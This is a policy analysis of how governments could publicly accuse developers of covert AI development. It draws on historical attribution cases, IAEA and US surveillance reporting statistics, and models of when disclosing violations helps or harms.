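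US intelligence rules now separate likelihood from confidence, which the public often confuses. Likelihood is the chance that something is true, and the rules define "very likely" as 80 to 95%. Confidence describes how good the evidence for that judgement is. An analyst might think it very likely that a company has trained a prohibited model but have low confidence because all the evidence comes from one source. The rules forbid analysts from stating both in the same sentence.

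### The Sony hack, 2014

In November 2014 hackers destroyed data at Sony Pictures and published its private emails. Sony was about to release *The Interview*, a comedy about a plot to kill North Korea's leader. On 19 December the FBI blamed the North Korean government. The Department of Justice's *Update in Sony Investigation* contains the FBI's three reasons:

- The malware resembled other malware that the FBI knew North Koreans had developed.
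- Several internet addresses written into the malware had communicated with addresses linked to known North Korean infrastructure.
- The tools resembled those in a 2013 attack on South Korean banks and media companies, which the FBI also attributed to North Korea.

The FBI said it was withholding other evidence to protect its sources and methods. Its three published reasons all depended on earlier attributions, so a reader who doubted those had little reason to accept the new one. Lemos (2014), in *FBI Investigation Confirms North Korea Behind Sony Network Breach*, reported that private experts had seen the same similarities. But hackers can copy code or route an attack through someone else's computer. The Parallax's *Should we be skeptical of government hack attributions?* cites the cybersecurity scholar Herbert Lin, who warned that identifying a computer does not identify the person using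 it or the organisation paying that person.

Several security specialists publicly doubted the FBI. Sam Glines, the chief executive of the security company Norse, went further and said that North Korea was "unequivocally" not responsible. Norse thought that disgruntled Sony employees had carried out the attack. The FBI heard the company's case and rejected it. In January 2015 the FBI's director, James Comey, added that the hackers had sometimes failed to hide their real internet addresses, and that only North Koreans used those addresses. This claim was more specific, but outsiders still could not check the addresses.

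Prosecutors presented a fuller case in September 2018, when they unsealed a 179-page criminal complaint against a North Korean programmer, Park Jin Hyok. They connected the Sony attack to the 2016 theft of $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank and to WannaCry, malware that locked computers around the world in 2017. Investigators had obtained about 100 search warrants for roughly 1,000 email and social media accounts. They traced links between the hackers' accounts and accounts that Park used for his work at a North Korean front company.

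The complaint against Park gave outsiders much more to compare with their own records. It did not expose secret surveillance, because investigators had obtained much of the evidence from companies under warrant. North Korea said that Park did not exist, and he has never stood trial, so no court has tested the evidence. The complaint came nearly four years after the FBI's first statement, but the United States had imposed sanctions within weeks of that statement. In an AI case, investigators might build similar evidence from cloud accounts and payments, but probably not before the hidden model was finished.

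### Warnings before the invasion of Ukraine, 2022

American and British officials had to overcome distrust left by the Iraq war when they warned that Russia might invade Ukraine. In December 2021 US officials told reporters that Russia was planning an offensive with up to 175,000 troops. On 22 January 2022 Britain named a former Ukrainian member of parliament, Yevhen Murayev, as a possible leader of a government that Moscow hoped to install. On 3 February the US State Department said that Russia planned to film a fake Ukrainian attack as a pretext for war. When a reporter asked for evidence, the department's spokesman said that he had just provided declassified information, but he offered no document or recording to support it.

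The troop buildup was easier to check. Commercial satellite companies published photographs of camps and vehicles near the border, and local people filmed trains carrying tanks. But this evidence could not prove what President Putin intended, and allies who saw the same buildup reached different conclusions. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, complained that the warnings were causing panic, and the head of the French armed forces later said that French intelligence had expected Russia to avoid such a costly invasion.

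On 17 February 2022, the US Secretary of State, Antony Blinken, addressed the UN Security Council. He acknowledged that earlier intelligence failures had made people doubtful, then said the United States expected Russia to manufacture a pretext, attack Ukraine with missiles and bombs, and advance on targets that included Kyiv. He said he would gladly accept the criticism if Russia did not invade, but it invaded a week later.

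The invasion confirmed the main warning, but not every claim. The fake video never appeared in the form officials had described. Publicity may have stopped the plan, or the information may have been wrong. US officials also wrongly expected Kyiv to fall within days.

The United States and Britain had staked their credibility on a public event that would happen soon or not at all. A government that accuses a developer of secret training has no such event to point to unless the developer releases the model. A release would prove that the model existed, but not which chips the developer had used or whether it had broken a rule. DeepSeek's preview of V4, for instance, did not settle the February claim about Blackwell chips.

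### Does it matter who makes the accusation?

For *Persuasion and Backlash from International Law in Global Swing States*, Chaudoin and Lim (2025) surveyed 6,742 people in India, Indonesia, South Africa and Turkey in October 2024. They told everyone that Russia had invaded Ukraine in 2022. One randomly chosen group also read that the United States had accused Russian leaders of war crimes, while another read the same accusation from the International Criminal Court (ICC). The control group read no accusation. Everyone then rated, from 0 to 100, how likely it was that Russian leaders had committed war crimes.

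Overall, the American accusation made people less likely to believe that Russia was guilty. The court's accusation had almost no average effect, but this concealed differences between groups. Chaudoin and Lim divided respondents by how much they already trusted the accuser and how guilty they already thought Russia was:

| Earlier view of Russia | Trust in the accuser | Effect of US accusation | Effect of ICC accusation |
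|---|---|---|---|
| Less likely guilty | Low | −3.2 points | −0.8 |
| Less likely guilty | High | −0.3 | +2.8 |
| More likely guilty | Low | −4.4 | −3.0 |
| More likely guilty | High | −0.7 | −0.7 |

Only the two largest American effects, both among people with low trust, were clearly different from zero. The court's effects of +2.8 and −3.0 were each borderline, but the difference between them was statistically clear.

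Chaudoin and Lim explain this with Bayes' rule. If *p* is a listener's initial belief that the accused is guilty, and *a* is the chance that the accuser's claims match the truth, the new belief is:

*p* × *a* ÷ [*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *a*)]

A listener who starts out thinking there is a 40% chance of covert development, and who thinks the accuser is right 80% of the time, moves to about 73% after the announcement. If the listener thinks the accuser is right only half the time, the estimate stays at 40%. If the listener thinks the accuser is right 30% of the time, it falls to about 22%.

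The United States also lost trust by making the accusation, while the court gained some, so a poorly received accusation may make the next one harder to believe. Chaudoin and Lim suggest that governments with little credibility abroad should work through international organisations. But the effects were small, and many respondents had probably already heard about the alleged war crimes. Neither message contained evidence, so the experiment did not test how much a photograph or document would have helped.

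*Cheerleading in Cyberspace* (Leal and Musgrave, 2023) reports another pair of experiments, which tested how endorsements from politicians, intelligence agencies and independent groups affected Americans' confidence in claims about who was behind a cyberattack. The country was polarised over the threat from Russia, but respondents reacted similarly when independent observers endorsed an attribution.

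### What outsiders could confirm about AI

Independent confirmation is easiest for the physical parts of an AI programme:

| Claim | Who could check it | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| A large data centre exists | Satellite companies, journalists | What its computers are doing |
| It has enough power for the alleged chips | Grid operators, engineers | Whether those chips are there |
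| Restricted chips reached it | Manufacturers, customs officers, lenders | Who used them, and for what |
| The developer trained a prohibited model | Inspectors with access to staff and records | Whether the records are complete |
| The model has a dangerous capability | Testers with a copy or access | Whether they tested the right version |

A power check can sometimes disprove an accusation. An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, or roughly twice that with its share of the server and cooling, so a site accused of running 8,000 of them would need about 11 megawatts. If the site's supply could deliver only 2 megawatts, the accusation would be wrong about the location or the number of chips. A supply of 15 megawatts would make the accusation possible, but an ordinary cloud business could use that much too.

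The purpose of a training run and the capability of an unreleased model are much harder to confirm. A government could give independent testers a stolen copy of the model, but this would reveal that it had the copy and might spread dangerous capabilities. If the developer released the model, anyone could test it, though the public version might be weaker than the one the developer uses internally.

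Outside confirmation also has to be independent. A hundred newspapers repeating one official add no evidence, just as Curveball's hundred reports all came from one man. Separate companies with their own logs are better, but they may share an interest in the accusation. The Internet Governance Project's *Understanding transnational attribution* points out that private groups produce important technical evidence but may have no incentive to name anyone publicly. A satellite company may stay silent to avoid losing customers, and a chip maker may do so to avoid admitting where its products went.

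### The risk of false accusations

If nobody can check the purpose of a training run, a government could invent one to justify sanctions or help its own companies. Opening its data centre might not clear the accused, because it could have moved the model elsewhere. It might also refuse inspection for an innocent reason, such as protecting trade secrets. If officials say that the developer has erased the evidence, finding nothing can seem to confirm the charge. The official who accused DeepSeek predicted that the company would erase the evidence.

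China has made this complaint about accusations of cyberattacks. *Cyber Attrition* recounts that after the United States blamed China for the 2015 theft of US government personnel records, China called for an end to "groundless accusations". In *Managing U.S.-China Tensions Over Public Cyber Attribution*, Levite, Lu and colleagues (2022) wrote that the two countries' different understandings of public attribution were increasingly damaging their relations.

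Eichensehr (2020) proposes an international legal rule that any state publicly blaming another for a cyberattack must give enough evidence for others to cross-check or corroborate the accusation. The United States, Britain, France and the Netherlands were resisting such standards at the time. Under the rule, a state would not have to publish its strongest secret evidence if other evidence was enough. For AI, details of a site, a date and a chip shipment might be enough to support a claim that banned hardware had arrived, but would do little to support a claim that someone had trained a prohibited model on it.

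Confidence levels would help if officials gave a separate one for each part of the accusation, as they did for the reactor at Al Kibar. The public could then see whether the most serious claim had the weakest support. But officials can lie about how confident they are, or be sincerely confident and still wrong.

A panel of outsiders with security clearances could examine the evidence before an announcement. It would need AI scientists and engineers, including some with no financial interest in the accused company or its competitors. It could publish whether it agreed, how many separate sources supported each claim and whether any member dissented. The panel would depend on the agency to show it everything. In Curveball's case, it would also have needed to question him, but the German service had refused to let even the CIA do that.

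A duty to correct would deal with errors that the review failed to catch. In October 2003, analysts working in Iraq reported that Curveball had made everything up, but the CIA recalled his reporting only after it interviewed him in March 2004. Some analysts blamed the delay on managers' worries about how an admission would look. The WMD Commission found that the agencies struggled to correct all the affected finished reports and briefings because they could not electronically trace which ones had relied on which source.

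Officials making an AI accusation would need to record each public claim and the evidence behind it. If a source proved unreliable, they could then withdraw the claim as publicly as they had made it, tell any allies who had repeated it, and review any sanctions that relied on it. Withdrawing a claim is harder when the person who made it was anonymous, because the public does not know whom to ask for a correction.

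## What can be reported in totals, and what do totals still reveal?

A government can publish how many covert AI programmes it has found without describing any of them. It then doesn't have to prove any individual case, and no company or state has an accusation to deny. But outsiders can't check the number, and anyone running hidden sites can compare it with the number they run.

No government appears to publish totals like this for covert AI development. The closest examples come from nuclear security and surveillance.

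### Nuclear trafficking

The IAEA set up its Incident and Trafficking Database in 1995 so that states could share information about nuclear and other radioactive material outside official control. States report incidents voluntarily, and the agency publishes the totals in a fact sheet. According to Nuclear Engineering International, states reported 4,626 incidents for the years 1993 to 2025.

That figure covers much more than smuggling. As IAEA's *Incident and Trafficking Database (ITDB)* explains, states also report lost material, improper disposal and scams in which someone offers harmless material as radioactive. The agency therefore divides the total into three groups:

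- Group I, with 359 incidents, covers confirmed or likely trafficking or malicious use.
- Group II, with 1,120, covers incidents where the state gave too little information to tell.
- Group III, with 3,147, covers incidents that probably had nothing to do with either.

Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026) notes that Group I, the most serious category, makes up nearly 8% of the total. IAEA (2024) reported 168 incidents for 2023, six of them in Group I. IAEA (2025) reported 147 for 2024, three of them in Group I. The drop from six to three is too small to show a trend.

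Changes in reporting can affect a total more than changes in crime do. The IAEA's total jumped to 236 incidents in 2025, which the agency attributed to states reporting older incidents late, according to the American Nuclear Society's *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport*. An earlier rise, in 2006 and 2007, occurred because one state changed its reporting practice. Only 34 of the 145 participating states reported anything in 2025, and the total can't show which of the others had no incidents and which had incidents they didn't report.

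Participating states can see the full database, while bodies such as Interpol have limited access. The public gets what IAEA (2017) called "a cross-section of the aggregated ITDB data". Even these totals can identify a case if a category contains only one. For example, the figures for 2006 included a single illegal possession of highly enriched uranium. The IAEA added that this was Georgia's seizure of 79.5 grams in Tbilisi, but anyone who had followed the news could have guessed that from the total.

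### Nuclear safeguards

The IAEA also publishes a yearly statement on safeguards, its checks on states' nuclear material. For 2024, it reported applying safeguards in 190 states, with more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. Of these states, 137 had accepted an additional protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. The agency had concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of those 137 states, and had so far reached that conclusion only for declared material in another 61. These groups total 136, so one state was in neither, but the figures alone do not show which one or why.

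The published material goes beyond totals. The background section that accompanies the statement for 2024 names Iran and discusses its unresolved safeguards issues, according to a summary on the blog Soldier of the Pen (2025). The full Safeguards Implementation Report has restricted circulation, but governments that receive it can discuss it in public. In June 2026 the *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) gave the two figures for 2025 as 75 and 63, and reported that the agency could draw no conclusion about material Iran had previously declared at several facilities. In the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), Britain, France, Germany and the United States added that the unverified material included 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

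Ukraine was also missing from the group of 75, because the war kept inspectors from checking some of its material. The agency had found nothing there to suggest a weapons programme. A published list of states without a clean result would have grouped Ukraine with Iran, though for very different reasons.

Restricted reports may not stay restricted for long. *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (Liechtenstein (2026)) described a confidential IAEA report on Iran that the Associated Press saw on 27 February, after member states had received it. The agency's board released a report on Iran, apparently the same one, on 4 March (IAEA (2026)).

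### US surveillance

US intelligence agencies publish much larger numbers. The best-known figure in ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) is the number of targets under Section 702, a law that lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad. The estimate for 2025 was 349,823, up 20% from 291,824 in 2024. HSToday's *ODNI Releases Annual Transparency Report on Use of National Security Authorities* gives the 2017 figure as 129,080. A foreigner who fears surveillance learns almost nothing from such a large total, which covers foreign governments, terrorism, weapons proliferation and, since April 2025, drug trafficking. The drugs category may explain some of the latest increase, but the total can't show how much.

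ODNI also explains its counting rules, under which totals for the same activity can move in opposite directions. For surveillance that needs an individual court order, an order covering four people counts as one order and four targets, and four orders against one person count as four orders and one target. Between 2024 and 2025, the number of orders fell from 342 to 278, while the number of targets rose from 602 to 606.

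ODNI often can't explain why a figure changed without revealing something sensitive, as one explanation it did give shows. When the National Security Agency (NSA) mentions Americans in its reports, it usually hides their names, but other agencies can ask to see them. The NSA disclosed 24,487 identities on request in 2025, up from 12,873 the year before. ODNI attributed the increase to a single report on foreign hackers' attempts to break into critical infrastructure. Anyone behind a hacking campaign of that size could now suspect that the NSA had detected it.

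US companies that receive national security orders for their customers' data may also publish figures, but only in bands. The USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 lets a company choose among four formats, in which narrower bands come with less detail or a longer delay. A company can separate the orders by type if it uses bands of 1,000 or 500. If it combines all types, it can use bands of 250, or bands of 100 if it reports once a year and waits another year before publishing.

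The lowest range in every reporting format starts at zero, so a company that received no orders publishes the same "0–99" as one that received 80. Twitter sued in 2014 for the right to publish exact figures, and a federal appeals court ruled for the government in 2023. The government was concerned that exact figures would show foreign adversaries which services it was watching and which were safe to use. In some formats, the law also makes companies wait 540 days before including the first order for a new service, because a sudden change from zero would be especially informative.

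### A report that names states

The State Department's yearly arms control compliance report, which contained the first public accusation about Russia's 9M729 missile, names states and describes their conduct. According to PolicyRisk's *Annual Report to Congress*, the law requires the report by 15 April, with the agreement of the head of intelligence and after consultation with the military. Loftis (2020), in *Assessing the 2020 Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Compliance Report*, notes that the report must be unclassified but may have classified annexes.

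The U.S. State Department (2025) put as much as it could in the unclassified version of its report for 2024, but some findings do not appear there. In an earlier edition, the U.S. State Department (2023) stated that it had addressed some compliance findings only in annexes classified as secret or top secret. The number of accusations in the public text is therefore a minimum for the total.

Naming states lets readers follow one country for decades. *Russian Arms Control Compliance* (Ford, 2020) looks back over 35 years of US findings about Moscow, which would be impossible with yearly totals. But the number of countries named is a poor measure of how many are cheating. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation found that the biological weapons section of the US findings covered only Russia in 2018 and several countries in 2019. This change in coverage does not show that more countries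 had started to violate the treaty.

Publishing names does not settle arguments about evidence either. The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department’s Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* criticised one edition of the State Department's compliance report for assigning blame with little evidence. Spring and Dodge (2012), of the conservative Heritage Foundation, called another edition "an exercise in ambiguity" in *Annual Compliance Report*.

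### What a violator can learn from a total

Suppose an agreement bans hidden AI data centres, and a state has four of them. The state knows that nobody else is breaking the agreement, and it trusts the government watching it to count correctly and publish everything it has found.

| Published figure | What the state learns |
|---|---|
| 4 | None of its sites is still secret |
| 1 | Three are still secret, though it does not know which three |
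| 0 | All four are still secret |
| 1–5 | The government has found at least one |
| 0–5 | Nothing |

The state can also use successive reports to test its concealment. Suppose one report gives a total of four sites, and the state then builds a fifth, with its power supply underground and its chips bought through new middlemen. If the next total is still four, the state learns that these methods worked and can copy them elsewhere. If the total rises to five, it learns that they failed.

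A band of 1–5 hides the result of that test and how many of the first four sites the government had found, though it still confirms that the government had found at least one. But if the state builds a sixth site and the published band changes to 6–10, the state learns that the government has found all six.

In practice, other states may be cheating too. Suppose a state has four secret sites and the announced total is six. If it believes that other states have at most three sites, it can infer that at least three of its own have been found. A low total is informative even without such an estimate. If the total is one, the state knows that at least three of its sites are still secret, however many other states are cheating. Any other violator with more than one site also knows that at least one of its sites has not been found.

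The total can also contain mistakes. If a state has four covert sites and the government announces that it has detected five, the state learns that either another state is cheating too or the government has counted an innocent site. It may not know which, but it has learned something about either its rivals or the government's intelligence.

### Ways to hide the exact number, and what they cost

Bands are easy to understand, but the public can't see changes within a band, so a rise from one hidden site to five would look like no change. If the band starts at zero, as the American ones do, officials do not confirm that they have found even one case. That protects sources best, but it gives legislators no evidence of a problem and violators no reason to worry.

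Delaying publication can protect secrets that lose their value with time. If officials wait three years to publish a count, the source may have retired and the state may have closed the site. But a developer could train and release several models in three years, so the count would come too late to affect most decisions about them. A delayed count can also help a violator that is still using the same methods, by showing the minimum time they worked.

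Several countries could pool their detections and publish one total to hide which country had found what. They would first have to compare cases to avoid counting the same site twice. If three countries have each found four sites, the combined number could be anywhere from four to twelve, depending on how many they found in common. But comparing cases means sharing the details that each country wanted to protect. Pooling also does little to hide a country's count from its partners. If only two countries contribute and their cases do not overlap, each can subtract its own number from the total and learn the other's.

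Officials could instead use a broader category, such as "serious breaches of AI controls", that combines hidden data centres, smuggled chips and stolen models. A violator would struggle to identify its own cases in the total, but other readers would struggle to tell what the total contained. Forty breaches might be forty small chip shipments or might include four secret frontier projects. The IAEA avoids some of this confusion by publishing separate totals for its three groups, but that brings back the small numbers that a broad category was supposed to hide.

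The most technical remedy is to add random noise, as the US Census Bureau did with the results of the 2020 census. Before publishing, officials would add or subtract a random amount. Statisticians often use the Laplace distribution, which makes small changes likely and large ones rare. If the average change is *b* sites, a published figure can shift the odds between two true counts that are *d* apart by at most a factor of

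*e*^(*d*/*b*)

A violator with four sites may want to know whether the government has found one of them or all four. If the government changes the reported count by an average of two sites, the report could shift the violator's odds by a factor of at most about 4.5. The violator would still learn something, but less than from an exact count.

This protection would make the figures much less useful. If the true count rose from three to five, there would be about a 28% chance that the published figure fell. If the true count stayed the same, readers could also get closer to it over time by averaging the published figures, because fresh noise tends to cancel out. Officials could prevent this by adding the same random amount every year, but then the difference between two years' figures would be exact and the test of the fifth site would work again.

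### Why small numbers are the main problem

A single case can't be picked out of a total as large as ODNI's Section 702 figure of 349,823. ODNI could add noise of a few hundred and readers would still see the same trend. With a count of four, any change large enough to hide one site would also change what the figure means. Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, has a similar problem with patient privacy, so it forbids researchers who use its data from publishing counts of 1 to 10. Under that rule, a yearly report on hidden frontier projects might never contain a number other than zero.

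Counts of hidden frontier projects would be small because few organisations have the chips and researchers to train a frontier model. There is no agreed list of these organisations, but they probably number in the dozens at most, and most are in the United States or China.

If few organisations could run a covert project, even modest detail in a published total could identify one of them. Suppose 20 organisations could run such a project, five of them belong to governments, and two of those five are in the same region. A report of "one government project" in that region would put both under suspicion, though one might be innocent, and the guilty one would know it had been detected.

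All the remedies except delay work less well when there are few cases. If the world's intelligence services have found four hidden projects between them, pooling their results still gives a total of four. A broader category raises the total only by adding other kinds of offence. Totals are therefore better suited to smuggled chips or fraudulent accounts, which can number in the thousands, than to hidden frontier projects.

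### What totals are good for

Totals are most useful to people who set budgets or supervise agencies. Almost 55% of the 730 thefts in the IAEA's database happened during transport, and the share has risen to nearly 70% in the past decade. Governments can see from these totals that they should spend more on securing transport, and no victim is embarrassed. If totals for AI cases showed that smugglers were moving from shipping chips to renting them abroad, a legislature could likewise shift money.

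A falling count is harder to interpret. If an agency finds six hidden sites one year and three the next, there may be fewer sites, better concealment, or fewer analysts looking. Figures on effort, such as the IAEA's count of verification activities, would help, but an intelligence service may not want to publish how hard it is looking. One solution is to publish a range and give legislators the exact count in private. The legislators could then confirm that the range was accurate and ask why the number had changed.

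Totals can't stop a particular programme, because they don't identify anyone to inspect or sanction. They also can't warn a particular victim. An AI company that reads about "three thefts of model weights" doesn't know whether it was one of the three. An electricity company couldn't tell from the National Security Agency's total of 24,487 disclosed identities whether hackers had targeted it. Officials would still have to contact such companies directly.

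### What an AI report could count

A government that reports totals would have to choose what to count. Anthropic could have headlined its February 2026 accusation with three developers, 24,000 accounts or 16 million exchanges. Three developers is a small enough number to point to particular companies. The number of accounts is safer to publish, but a developer could double it by using each account half as much.

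| What to count | What it would miss | What could change the total without any change in covert work |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden data centres above a set size | Rented computing and small research clusters | A new size threshold |
| Restricted chips that officials seized | Chips that got through | More inspections |
| Distillation campaigns | Campaigns that companies did not notice or report | Counting linked campaigns separately |
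| Thefts of model weights | Undetected thefts | A new duty to report them |
| Private warnings that officials sent | Findings they kept secret | A new policy on when to warn |

The last row counts the government's own actions, much as US officials have published how many software flaws they disclosed to manufacturers. Publishing this count would let legislators check that an agency was acting on what it found, without directly revealing to a violator how many sites were still secret.

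Companies could supply some of the figures. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) suggests that AI developers could voluntarily report incidents, known cases of misuse, outside audits and the results of safety tests. Krawec rates this as moderately feasible because developers already publish some safety information about their models. Full lists of the hardware in each data centre would go confidentially to an international body, which does not yet exist. Krawec's most practical proposal is a public database of news reports, company announcements, patents and shipping records about AI. Researchers could count cases from it without exposing a secret source, though they would miss cases that left no public trace.

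Changing the definitions could easily distort any such series. Suppose officials count hidden sites with more than 5,000 advanced chips and report three in 2027. The next year they lower the threshold to 1,000 chips and report seven. If four of the seven have fewer than 5,000 chips, the count under the old threshold is still three and nothing has got worse. Officials could make this clear by publishing both figures for a year, but a violator could then subtract one from the other and learn that the government had found exactly four smaller sites.

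Keeping the threshold fixed solves the problem only temporarily. As chips improve, a developer can do the same training with fewer of them, so a project could drop out of the total while remaining just as dangerous. If the threshold were based on computing work instead of chips, ordinary projects would gradually grow past it and be counted.

The report would also need a rule for dates. Officials could assign a site to the year its owner built it, the year they found it or the year they confirmed its purpose. The year of construction is best for studying trends, but using it means revising old figures whenever officials find an old site. If they publish a figure of two for 2027 and change it to three in 2029, a state that built a site in 2027 may conclude that officials found it only recently. It would then know roughly which period to examine when looking for their source.

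## When does going public help, and when does it do harm?

Announcing a covert AI programme can put pressure on its developer, build support for sanctions, warn possible victims and let voters judge how their government responds. It can also cause the government to lose an intelligence source, start a confrontation, or lead others to copy the programme or race against it. Most of the evidence for these effects concerns nuclear weapons and war.

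### What publicity can achieve

*The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (Carnegie and Carson, 2018) reports that human rights studies have typically found that public condemnation pushes the accused state to comply. It also describes a nuclear case in which exposure seems to have helped. In 1975 the United States correctly concluded that South Korea was moving towards a nuclear weapon. US officials quietly consulted countries that might supply South Korea, gave newspapers authorised leaks, and threatened to cut $225 million a year in military aid. In January 1976 South Korea suspended talks on a reprocessing plant, which would have separated plutonium from used fuel, and that December it suspended its formal weapons programme.

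It is hard to know how much the leaks contributed, because the private threats might have been enough. South Korea relied on the United States for trade, loans and military protection. Brazil was less dependent, and publicity failed there. US officials expected Brazil to resist but disclosed its nuclear work anyway. Their pressure angered both Brazil and Argentina. The two neighbours had recently quarrelled over hydroelectric resources, but now they began to cooperate on nuclear technology. A Chinese AI company might want American chips, but it would not depend on Washington as South Korea did.

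Publicity can also build support for sanctions against parties other than the accused. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that after the October leak about Megaspeed, members of both US parties pushed for new investigations and for stricter chip export controls in the year-end defence bill. But the story also included a scandal over Jensen Huang's own conduct, which led him to resign as Nvidia's chief executive before the board reinstated him 11 days later. A dull official statement about diverted chips might have attracted much less attention in Congress.

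Whether a warning needs to be public depends on how many people are in danger. If thieves have copied one company's model weights, officials can call the company. If a hidden model can find flaws in widely used software, any hospital or water company that runs the software is a possible victim, and officials can't call them all. Even then, officials could describe the flaws and the fixes without mentioning the model.

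Voters and legislators can't judge how their government responds to a programme they don't know exists. Without the Megaspeed leak, they might never have learned that Trump had reportedly decided not to act. After the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, incoming committee chairs promised to examine Nvidia and chip sales, among other technology issues.

### What publicity can damage

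Of the harms from going public, the loss of sources has the best historical support. Examples include the graves that Serbian leaders dug up and the CIA's complaints after the Cuban missile crisis. Publicity can also ruin a private settlement. Carnegie and Carson recount that in 1975 Brazil secretly agreed to cancel its order for German reprocessing plants in exchange for American arms and security guarantees, but withdrew after someone leaked the deal to the US press. A covert AI developer might likewise be willing to stop quietly but refuse if the public would see it giving in to a foreign government.

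Most of the evidence on escalation concerns what officials feared. In his book *Secret Wars*, Austin Carson argues that states sometimes conceal even other states' covert activity to keep a war limited (E-International Relations, *Austin Carson*, 2019). The US silence after Israel bombed the Syrian reactor fits this argument, but nobody can know whether Syria would have retaliated if the US had spoken publicly.

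An announcement can spread a dangerous technique if it explains how the programme worked. Even if it doesn't, other developers can learn that the technique is possible. Suppose officials revealed that a small team had matched a frontier model with a tenth of the usual number of chips. Other teams would learn that such a method was worth looking for and roughly what result to aim for.

There is better evidence that disclosure can add to the pressure to race, as Truman's 1949 announcement did in Congress.

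### Can exposing a violation weaken the rule?

Carnegie and Carson accept that publicity often strengthens rules but describe two ways in which it can weaken them. They call the first the pessimism mechanism. A state may obey a rule partly because it believes most others do and that breaking it would damage its reputation. If it learns that violations are common, it will expect less disgrace from committing one. Similarly, researchers have found that taxpayers and juvenile gangs underestimate how often others break a rule when violations are hard to see.

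The second is the threat mechanism, which a single violation can trigger. A state that learns of a rival's secret weapon may want its own for protection, even if every other state is obeying the rule.

Carnegie and Carson combine these ideas in a game with three states. State A may break a rule. An enforcer can see whether it has, but state B can't. If the enforcer publishes a violation, A either gives up its programme or accepts the punishment. B then decides whether to break the rule too. Under the model's assumptions, the enforcer's best choice is:

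| | A would give up its programme | A would keep its programme |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk that B follows | Publish | Publish |
| High risk that B follows | Publish | Conceal |

The enforcer should conceal a violation only when publicity would fail to stop the violator and would probably lead another state to copy it. Otherwise the enforcer should publish, partly because hiding a violation brings criticism if the truth comes out later. The model assumes that the enforcer never makes a false accusation, so it doesn't cover mistakes like those made about Iraq in 2003.

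Carnegie and Carson tested the argument against how the United States handled 13 secret nuclear programmes that were active after 1967. They judged that both conditions for concealment held in five cases: Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa and Iraq before 1990. The United States concealed what it knew about those five and disclosed what it knew about the other eight: Algeria, Argentina, Brazil, Libya, North Korea, South Korea, Taiwan and Iraq after 1990. All 13 decisions fit the argument, although the United States had other reasons to stay quiet about Pakistan.

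Israel's nuclear arsenal is the most complete example of concealment. By 1969 the United States had determined that Israel had a nuclear weapon, and officials saw no way to make Israel give it up. They feared that Egypt and Syria would ask for Soviet nuclear protection and might later build their own bombs. They also worried that more distant countries would be less willing to sign the new Non-Proliferation Treaty. In July 1969 Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, wrote that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". When Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir, visited in September, the two governments agreed to keep the arsenal secret.

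The secret was never complete. Egypt's president warned publicly of a possible Israeli bomb in 1960, and The New York Times reported in July 1970 that the United States assumed Israel had one. US officials expected such leaks but hoped that some doubt would remain and would delay other countries' weapons by at least five to ten years.

The documents are good evidence of what US officials believed, but they can't show what Egypt or Japan would have done after an announcement. Carnegie and Carson also define publicity broadly, counting private messages to other governments and international bodies. The South Korean case consisted largely of quiet talks and leaks. Their results are therefore better evidence about when a government shares a finding with anyone than about when it should hold a press conference.

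Carnegie and Carson argue that friendship does not fully explain which countries the United States exposed. They note that it kept quiet about Iraq and India, though neither was an ally, and disclosed the work of South Korea, which was. They concede that friendship may have played some part, especially in the case of Pakistan.

### How secrecy shields violators

Concealing a violation protects the violator from pressure, and it can also weaken the rule. Carnegie and Carson acknowledge that if other states know the enforcer sometimes hides violations, its silence no longer reassures them. They may then arm themselves against a programme that does not exist. The enforcer could promise to publish everything, but other states would have reason to doubt the promise, because the enforcer would be tempted to break it as soon as it found a violation that it could not stop and that others might copy.

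After the 1991 Gulf War, the world discovered how far Iraq's nuclear programme had advanced, and it became apparent that the United States had hidden some of what it knew. The IAEA gained stronger powers in the following years. Carnegie and Carson think governments may have wanted this partly because they no longer trusted one country to decide which violations to reveal. An international body would find it harder to suppress a finding because many states take part in its work. But Carnegie and Carson argue in their later book that such a body can still keep sensitive details confidential.

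No agreement on frontier AI is in force, so publicity can erode little compliance now. But new rules may be the most fragile, so a series of announced violations could keep a future agreement from becoming established. Even without an agreement, an announcement can do harm by making others feel threatened. If the US government announced that a Chinese company was close to a dangerous capability, American developers could use the news as a reason to shorten their own safety tests.

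Concealment also works only if the government knows something that others don't. If journalists can make such discoveries, as they did with the Blackwell rack in Shanghai, someone else may announce the finding even if the government stays silent.

### An illustrative decision model

A simple illustrative model can compare the immediate gain from disclosure with the later loss of intelligence. Its numbers do not come from any real case.

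Let stopping one covert programme be worth 1. A government has found a programme and has a 0.3 chance of stopping it through quiet pressure. Disclosure would raise that chance to 0.6, for a gain of 0.3. But disclosure would also help other developers hide, so the government's chance of detecting each later programme would fall from 0.5 to 0.35. Each detection is worth 0.3, the chance that quiet pressure then stops the programme. The cost for each later programme is therefore:

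(0.5 − 0.35) × 0.3 = 0.045

| Later programmes | Gain now | Later cost | Net result of disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.18 | +0.12 |
| 6 | 0.30 | 0.27 | +0.03 |
| 7 | 0.30 | 0.315 | −0.015 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.45 | −0.15 |

Disclosure helps on balance if the government expects four later programmes but not if it expects ten. The break-even point is about 6.7 programmes (0.3 ÷ 0.045).

Whether going public helps depends heavily on the source. If the government could cite public filings, its later chance of detection might fall only to 0.45. The loss would then be 0.015 for each later programme, and disclosure would do more good than harm for up to 20 of them. If the government instead relies on the original source and plans to announce its later discoveries too, each detection is worth 0.6. The loss per programme doubles from 0.045 to 0.09, and disclosure does more harm than good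 if there are more than three later programmes. A government that expects to make many accusations therefore has more reason to protect its sources.

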